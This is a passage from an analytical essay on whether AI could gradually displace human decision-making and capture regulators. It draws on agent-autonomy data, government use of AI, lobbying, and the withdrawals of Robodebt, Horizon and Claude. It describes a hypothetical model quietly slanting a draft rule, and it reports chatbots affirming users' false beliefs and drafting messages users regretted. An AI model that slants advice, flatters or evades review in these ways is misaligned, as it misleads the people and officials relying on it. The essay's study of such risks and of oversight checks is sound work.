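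These companies are a poor sample of the economy, because they build the tools, understand them best and compete on speed. They are more useful as an example of how delegation proceeds when there are few obstacles.

### Letting agents act without approval

The clearest data on how individuals hand over decisions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. By default, it asks for permission before each action, but users can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used the tool fewer than 50 times let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in more than 40 per cent.

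Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are an uncertain measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in about a sixth of cases they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is paying attention, but hasn't necessarily checked its work.

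The comparison between newer and older users has another weakness. Most people who reach 750 sessions like the tool, so some may have trusted it more from the start. But the increase is gradual, as the scenario's first claim predicts, and users could have given the models more autonomy than they did, so how much people delegate depends on habit and trust as well as on what the AI can do.

Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. People were therefore least involved where mistakes are presumably hardest to spot, partly because they don't want to approve hundreds of small steps. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering,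 where work is easier to test and undo than it is in regulation.

All these figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the actions. Anthropic often couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, so actual human involvement may be higher.

### Ordinary firms

Most workplaces are far from this point. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. Peter Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a 2025 MIT report that found 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return on generative AI.

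This is evidence against the claim that companies already depend on AI, since a firm that gains nothing from a tool can drop it. It is weaker evidence about whether they will depend on AI next year, because companies often pay for a new technology well before they reorganise around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

Averages also understate how much some firms use AI. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) says that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", such as writing a whole report. But Anthropic measured the share of business traffic, not of companies, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. A company may also have someone read what Claude writes before acting on it.

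For *Humans in the Loop* (2026), Armstrong and Shah's MIT group interviewed managers, developers and workers at more than 20 companies, mostly large ones, in healthcare, retail, manufacturing and finance. Where companies had adopted generative AI, staff did less of the task themselves and more supervising. Some customer service agents, for example, had stopped talking to customers and instead watched a chatbot do it.

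The study found no consistent effect on skills. Some tools let novices do work that used to need experience, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Employers had a lot of say in which kind they got. Armstrong and Shah see a useful precedent in airline pilots and power-plant operators, who have supervised automatic systems for decades and whose employers know a good deal about keeping them alert.

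The move into supervision counts against the simplest version of the scenario, in which people stop being involved. But it also puts more of them in the position of the radiologists and pathologists in the experiments, who had to notice when a usually reliable system was wrong. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports the MIT findings alongside an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests for approval wear down people's attention and that long periods of automation erode their ability to supervise. Armstrong and Shah interviewed people about the first few years of adoption, which is too early to see the second effect. They also studied only twenty-odd companies that agreed to take part, so their findings can't show how common any of this is.

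### Government

Governments count their AI systems more often than they record what the systems decide. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies. The agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for a March 2024 report and found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes.

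Such counts give the same weight to a chatbot that helps staff find the holiday policy as to a model that scores every benefit claim. They are also out of date, and current use is probably much higher. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked a more useful question, which was whether central government bodies had assessed the risks of their AI systems. The bodies reported 433 systems and hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of those in use. A government that hasn't assessed a system probably doesn't know how much its staff rely on it.

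Individual cases give a better idea of who decides:

| Field | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, Germany | Issues assessments automatically, which the law has allowed since 2017 | Handle the returns that the software singles out, and any objections |
| Benefits, Britain | Flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit as possible fraud | Decide whether to pay |
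| Policing, United States | Suggests suspects by facial recognition | Investigate and make arrests |
| Defence, Israel | Reportedly marked people as possible militants | Approve the strikes |

Only the German tax offices let software make the final decision, in routine cases that taxpayers can appeal. Much of that software applies fixed rules that officials wrote, so it is older automation rather than AI somewhat smarter than humans. Still, the German case shows that a democracy can hand over a whole class of decisions through ordinary legislation, with little controversy.

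In the British case, officials keep the formal authority, but the model selects which claims get a closer look. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the government's own assessment had found that the model flagged people of some ages and nationalities more than others. An official who reviews only flagged claims is unlikely to notice this, because they would have to compare those claims with the ones that weren't flagged.

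Police and militaries can rely on AI even more heavily. In January 2025 the Washington Post found that 15 US police departments had arrested people whom facial recognition had picked out, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, the system chose most of the targets, even though a person approved every strike.

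These cases show the worst results of relying on AI, because journalists look for failures. They can't show how often officials overrule a system, and few governments publish that figure. Some governments also use AI to help draft laws and rules, which is more directly relevant to regulatory capture than anything in the table.

### Conversations that could distort judgment

Anthropic has also looked for signs that AI weakens people's control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

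Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude to rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It is severe, for example, when an AI confirms that the user is the target of a government plot.

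A severe risk of users forming false beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 per cent. In another 0.018 per cent, users had followed the AI's advice in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, and regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

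The rates varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, the largest category.

Moderate or severe potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from a different set of conversations, in which users had chosen to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Different people may have been giving feedback by the end, or the same people may have come to trust AI more. Claude's ratings are also rough. In a sample that people checked, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of theirs, but one level on the four-level scale can separate moderate from severe.

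More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A developer that trained its models to earn approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, much as Christiano predicted for goals that are easy to measure.

The study covers private users, mostly with personal problems, so it offers little evidence about regulators or companies. By design, it counts deference or lost skill as disempowerment only if a person's beliefs, values or actions suffer. A supervisor at the Office could therefore follow the system's advice all day and not be counted. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link to the larger scenario. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have stopped exercising their own judgment, then important work could gradually stop reflecting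 what anyone values, even while humans still formally do it.

### What the public would allow

People's willingness to let AI govern depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In 2019, IE University in Madrid asked about 2,500 adults in eight European countries whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and about 25 per cent did. Its 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries asked about replacing some members of parliament with an AI that had access to the respondent's data. 51 per cent of the Europeans favoured the idea, while 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

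European support for rule by AI probably did not double in two years. The later question included having fewer politicians, which many people would like with or without AI. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so respondents were judging something few of them had used.

Administrative uses get more support. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how big a role AI should play in various tasks. About 70 per cent accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent in identifying criminal suspects. A small role could mean anything from sorting files to choosing whom to investigate, so these answers don't amount to consent to the German or British arrangement.

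Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked adults who had already used AI about handing over 45 everyday and work tasks to an AI agent. People who trusted the agent more, or expected to save money, wanted it to do more. Many said they were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. Mills recommends a similar arrangement for the FCA. It would keep formal authority with people, but whether they kept real authority would depend on how often they used their final say to refuse.

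## Who influences AI regulators now

A government could order companies to keep people in charge of important decisions, but only if its officials and legislators were free to give that order. The scenario would therefore depend largely on whether the AI could influence regulators. So far, the best-documented influence on AI regulation comes from companies, although some governments have begun using AI to draft and sort their own rules.

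### What experts expected in 2024

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

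The interviews show what informed people worried about, but they don't establish what companies had achieved. The most commonly mentioned channel is also the hardest to study, because nobody keeps a record of the bills that no legislator dared to propose. Lobbying and campaign donations are easier to study because lobbyists must report their fees and campaigns must report their donors.

### Lobbyists and written comments

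Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). In early 2026 Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). The watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

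Spending is a poor measure of influence. Axios (2025) noted that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. In July 2025, days after its chief executive met President Trump, the company announced that it could resume selling one of its AI chips to China, a change it had openly requested. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* treats the relaxed chip policy as one of the rewards big spenders received. But the government was also negotiating with China over rare minerals, and officials argued that chip sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia probably influenced the decision, but nobody has shown that its influence was decisive.

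The companies also want different policies. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it lobbied on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards. Anthropic supports strict limits on chip exports, which Nvidia has fought, so their combined spending is a poor guide to which way policy should move.

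Companies can also try to influence agencies through written comments, which US agencies must invite on most proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less evidence than other groups' comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Business comments should have contained the most evidence if companies were swamping officials with technical material. The study finds little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

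However, the study counts references to sources, so it may miss a company's unpublished test results, which could be the most valuable information the company has. It also leaves out reports that commenters attached, and it can't cover private meetings. An agency's reply to a comment doesn't prove that the comment influenced the rule. The study cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

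AI may make public comments a more powerful tool for influencing regulators. In 2025 an air-quality regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing its plan to cut pollution from gas heaters, and then narrowly rejected the plan. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had used an AI-powered platform to generate the comments, and that some of the supposed senders knew nothing about them. The comments may not have changed any board member's vote, but the campaign shows how easily one side can now appear to have wide public support.

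### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. It raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million of this, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. The full amount may be larger, because an affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. NOTUS reported that the network and its allied nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

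A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

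After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

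These results are good evidence that AI companies can't simply buy elections, at least when voters dislike the product, but weaker evidence that the money had no effect on legislators. White argues that the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. A legislator who watched one network spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide to avoid regulating AI, which would be the kind of agenda-setting Wei's experts had in mind. But the losses in November should have made the threat of such spending less frightening.

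The companies also support both parties. By late October, groups favourable to AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). That should give them some allies in both parties. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nobody can yet compare its votes with the spending.

### The fight over state laws

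Much of this money is spent on influencing preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would let one large state set policy for the whole country. That argument is reasonable if a good federal law replaces the state laws, but otherwise preemption removes the only rules there are.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them.

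Later proposals placed more requirements on the companies. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year. The draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

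This history supports one of the scenario's assumptions, that well-funded companies can bring back a proposal even after a 99–1 defeat. But it doesn't fit a simple story of capture, because the duties attached to preemption grew even as the companies spent more. Congress might still pass a version that keeps the preemption and drops the duties. Or it might pass both and leave an agency to define "unsafe", probably with the companies' advice.

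State legislatures have passed laws that much of the industry opposed, though companies often got the bills weakened first. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

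In New York, the legislature passed a bill co-written by Bores that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, the governor negotiated the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the rest of the law closer to California's. This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture than most do, because anyone can compare the two versions, and the industry openly wanted the change. But the governor may have wanted to match California anyway, and it's hard to say that the public interest required the higher fines. If this was capture, it was weak capture, since New Yorkers still got a new safety law.

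### Europe's postponed rules

Technology companies spend about €151 million a year lobbying the European Union's institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to an October 2025 count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a possible case of regulatory capture in AI. While the EU was still writing its AI Act, OpenAI sent officials a white paper arguing for a narrow definition of which general-purpose systems count as high-risk. The paper also suggests that experts' popularity on social media could sway officials, but notes that the effect of popularity on regulation still needs study.

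The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission publicly refused, but that November it proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The postponed rules include Article 14, which requires human oversight.

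Policy clearly moved in the direction companies had asked for, but it's less clear that the companies caused the change. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, so enforcing the original date would have meant punishing firms for not meeting standards that weren't finished. The US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules, and European leaders were worried about falling behind. Industry may have contributed to the delay, since more than half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies, according to another count by Corporate Europe Observatory, but the committee could have been slow because the work was difficult.

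Meng and Rode estimated what would have happened to the Waxman–Markey climate bill without lobbying. No one has made a similar estimate for AI rules, so although companies appear to have delayed and softened several of them, the size of their effect is unknown.

### Do safety rules protect big companies?

Companies that ask for regulation may also be trying to capture it. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic wants safety rules to shut out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation in October 2025. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, an organisation linked to the Public First network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, but such a restriction can free other donors' money for campaigns.

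The economic reasoning behind the accusation is sound. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for safety audits, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The established companies could sincerely support the rule and still profit from it. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture, which it considers a subtler and more lasting danger.

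But the size of the effect depends on how legislators write the rule. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would not face them. A threshold like this puts the burden on the companies that supposedly wanted protection. It could still discourage a smaller company from growing past it, though most start-ups are far below $500 million.

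Accusations of regulatory capture also help companies that want no rules at all. If both supporting and opposing a safety rule count as evidence of capture, the term no longer distinguishes one position from the other. Critics should have to say which clause would harm competitors, and whether a different clause would protect the public equally well without that harm. Removing an audit requirement altogether would help a $10 billion company as well as a start-up.

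Disagreement between the large developers gives regulators some protection against both kinds of capture. If one company says a test is impossible and another is already running it, officials don't have to rely on either company's word. Regulators lose this protection when the companies agree, for example about whether anyone should slow them all down.

Governments can also run their own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. Officials who read its report had information that hadn't come from the developer. But companies give the institute early access to their models largely by choice, so it has a reason to keep them cooperative, though it doesn't seem to have held back in its published results so far.

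### AI that writes and sorts the rules

Several governments now use AI in making rules, which is closer to what happens at the Retail Finance Office. Descriptions of these systems often overstate the AI's power, so it helps to distinguish what each system does from who approves the result.

| Government | What the AI does | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Drafts regulations | Department officials, then White House reviewers |
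| US Department of Government Efficiency (2025) | Suggested federal rules to repeal | Officials at each agency |
| United Arab Emirates | Tracks the effects of laws and suggests changes | The country's rulers and cabinet |
| Albania | Serves as a "minister" for public procurement | The prime minister has legal responsibility |
| Britain | Sorts consultation responses into themes | Officials check the themes and write the policy |
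| Porto Alegre, Brazil (2023) | Wrote a city ordinance | Councillors voted for it |

The American case is probably the most important. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation. It could produce a draft in under 20 minutes. The department's top lawyer said the aim was "good enough" rules. The public can still comment on these rules, and courts can still strike them down. But if officials use the saved time to issue more rules, they may spend less time thinking about each.

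The Department of Government Efficiency used AI to look for rules to abolish. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a presentation set a goal of eliminating half of about 200,000 federal regulations, and that staff had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of housing rules. A housing department employee said the tool had misread the law in places. The White House said it hadn't approved any single plan. Repeal can be just as valuable to a regulated company as a new rule, and people who direct a tool to search for rules to remove have already biased it toward repeal.

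In 2025, the Emirati government set up an office to connect its laws with court rulings and data on public services, so that AI could recommend amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. The country has no elected legislature with the power to reject the amendments, so people outside the government would find it harder than in the United States to discover and correct a slant in the AI's recommendations.

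Albania's case is the least informative, though it sounds the most dramatic. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that an AI called Diella would join the cabinet and gradually take over decisions on public contracts, to prevent corruption. The decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, which a state agency built with help from Microsoft. In December, the agency's director was under house arrest in an investigation into alleged contract-rigging. Whatever the outcome of the case, Diella is only as trustworthy as the people who control its software.

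Sorting consultation responses is quite similar to producing the invented Office's twelve-page summary. The British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have reread them all. They may well have checked a sample, as a good auditor would.

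The Brazilian ordinance concerned stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before the councillor who had proposed it revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The subject was minor and the law may have been good, but the council enacted it without knowing where the text had come from.

### Borrowing a regulated company's model

The Department of Transportation regulates driverless cars, including those of Waymo. Waymo and Google have the same parent company, Alphabet. If officials asked Google's Gemini to draft a rule on driverless cars, the first version would come from a sister company of a firm they regulate. There's no public evidence that the department has done this, or that Gemini would favour Waymo, but a supplier could gain real authority this way without meeting any officials.

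The model could slant a draft by leaving an expensive safety test off the list of options, giving more space to the studies that found it unnecessary, and then proposing a threshold that existing cars already meet. An official could check the draft's stated reasons fairly easily, but would notice the missing test only if they already knew about it. Google wouldn't have to plan any of this. A model that had learned about driverless cars mostly from documents the industry wrote could reproduce the industry's assumptions, which would be cultural capture without any socializing between officials and the industry.

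If the draft favoured Waymo because someone at Alphabet had trained Gemini to favour it, Alphabet would have gained real authority. That authority would have passed to the model instead if Gemini favoured less inspection of AI systems in general, regardless of what Alphabet wanted.

Officials could check for such a slant by giving the same task to models from several companies, or by swapping the names of Waymo and a rival to see whether the draft changes. Neither check would reveal an assumption that all the models shared. For consultations, officials could also read a random sample of the original responses. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 responses to the Retail Finance Office warn about a flaw in the testing standard, and the system omits them all from its summary. A supervisor who reads 20 responses at random has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the warnings. Reading 100 would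 take about a day and raise the chance to 64 per cent. The supervisor would still have to notice that the warning was missing from the summary.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is more pessimistic about such procedures. In its imagined future, elected representatives still vote, but mostly to ratify recommendations from systems they can't understand. In its simulation, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The paper therefore proposes protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring people to deliberate on some decisions without relying on AI. The dates come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of any regulator, so they're a poor forecast. The paper's underlying concern is more persuasive, because every check just described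 requires staff who know the subject and have time to examine it.

### No known capture by AI itself

No AI system with aims of its own is known to have captured a regulator. In each case above, people chose to use the AI and set its task, whether that was drafting a rule faster, finding rules to repeal or generating thousands of comments. Some of those people were trying to influence policy, but no public evidence suggests that the AI systems were.

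This is reassuring about the present, but it isn't a strong test. Most of these systems have been in use for less than two years, and a subtle slant would look like an ordinary policy choice or mistake. Few governments publish the instructions they give an AI or the text it produces. If the Department of Transportation released Gemini's first drafts alongside its final rules, outsiders could at least see how much people had edited and whether the remaining AI text repeatedly favoured the same companies.

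## Attempts to withdraw automated systems already in use

A regulator that found its AI system slanting the rules would still have to remove it. The scenario's fourth claim is that no single decision-maker would be willing to bear the burden of doing so. No government is known to have tried to remove an AI that had captured its regulator, so the best evidence comes from organisations that tried to withdraw ordinary software or AI for other reasons. The time they needed ranged from four days to more than 25 years, in a case where the withdrawal was still unfinished.

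### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in welfare. Previously, officials had treated a mismatch between reported income and tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers what a person had earned and when. Robodebt's software instead divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and counted the result as real earnings unless the person could prove otherwise.

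Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would show A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight they spent on benefits.

Catherine Holmes's royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law, but that the proposal reached the cabinet without the warning. Recipients began complaining in large numbers at the end of 2016. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and few people heard about the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish them. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department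 cancelled her debt, which removed the need for a judgment.

A second lawsuit, by Deanna Amato, succeeded. The government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging was unlawful, and in November 2019, five years after the first warning, the government stopped relying on it alone. It later announced refunds of about A$721 million.

The department could technically have dropped the averaging at almost any time. It took so long because officials and ministers were defending an earlier decision and the budget already included the savings. The case is evidence that lock-in can occur without technical dependence, and that courts can end it.

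### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. Some of the shortfalls came from errors in the software. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

Post Office branch managers noticed errors in the Horizon accounting system almost immediately. One of them, Alan Bates, complained in 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. But each manager could see only one branch's accounts, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. English law also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. Wyn Williams, who chaired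 the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people on evidence from its Horizon software between 2013 and 2015, after a lawyer warned that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs, but it remained dependent on the software long afterwards. In 2019, 555 claimants led by Alan Bates won a High Court ruling that the early versions of Horizon were unreliable. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

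Branches were still using a later version of Horizon in 2025. The Post Office had tried to build a replacement, but the project ran late and over budget, so it kept extending Fujitsu's contract. It couldn't switch Horizon off without a replacement, because a branch can't open without a way to keep accounts. This resembles carbon lock-in on a smaller scale.

The order of events suggests that the Retail Finance Office could stop acting on its AI system's recommendations within a day, even if it needed three years to replace the system. Until then, it could use the system only to sort the firms' returns.

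### Removing Claude from the US government

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Because the dispute was over the contract, it tests how easily a government can stop using an AI system once it has decided to, but provides little evidence about whether a government would notice harm.

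Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the federal purchasing agency suspended Claude the same day, and that the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told staff that it would disable Claude and asked them to find out what depended on it, which suggests that the department didn't already know. Most of these agencies had adopted Claude recently, so they probably had few systems that depended on it.

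The Pentagon needed more time, and the president's order allowed it six months to phase out Claude. A memo of 5 March told military departments to finish within 180 days, or by 1 September. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude was also part of Maven, the system run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence.

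*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military used Claude in the war after the ban. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Other parts of the military moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

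A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but each replacement needed security approval. Staff also had to rebuild the connections between the model and other software, and learn new habits. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its successor made different ones.

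The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo (2026), in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the removal more than a month past the deadline. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to Claude being built into several systems. The dates fit the shorter estimate better.

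Removing an embedded AI system from a military at war therefore took about seven months, which is slow for a software change but much faster than the scenario assumes for the Retail Finance Office. The effect on operations is less clear. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but he had an obvious interest in saying so, and no independent assessment is public.

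The courts affected the penalties against Anthropic more than the Pentagon's move to other suppliers. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the orders against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a different law, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

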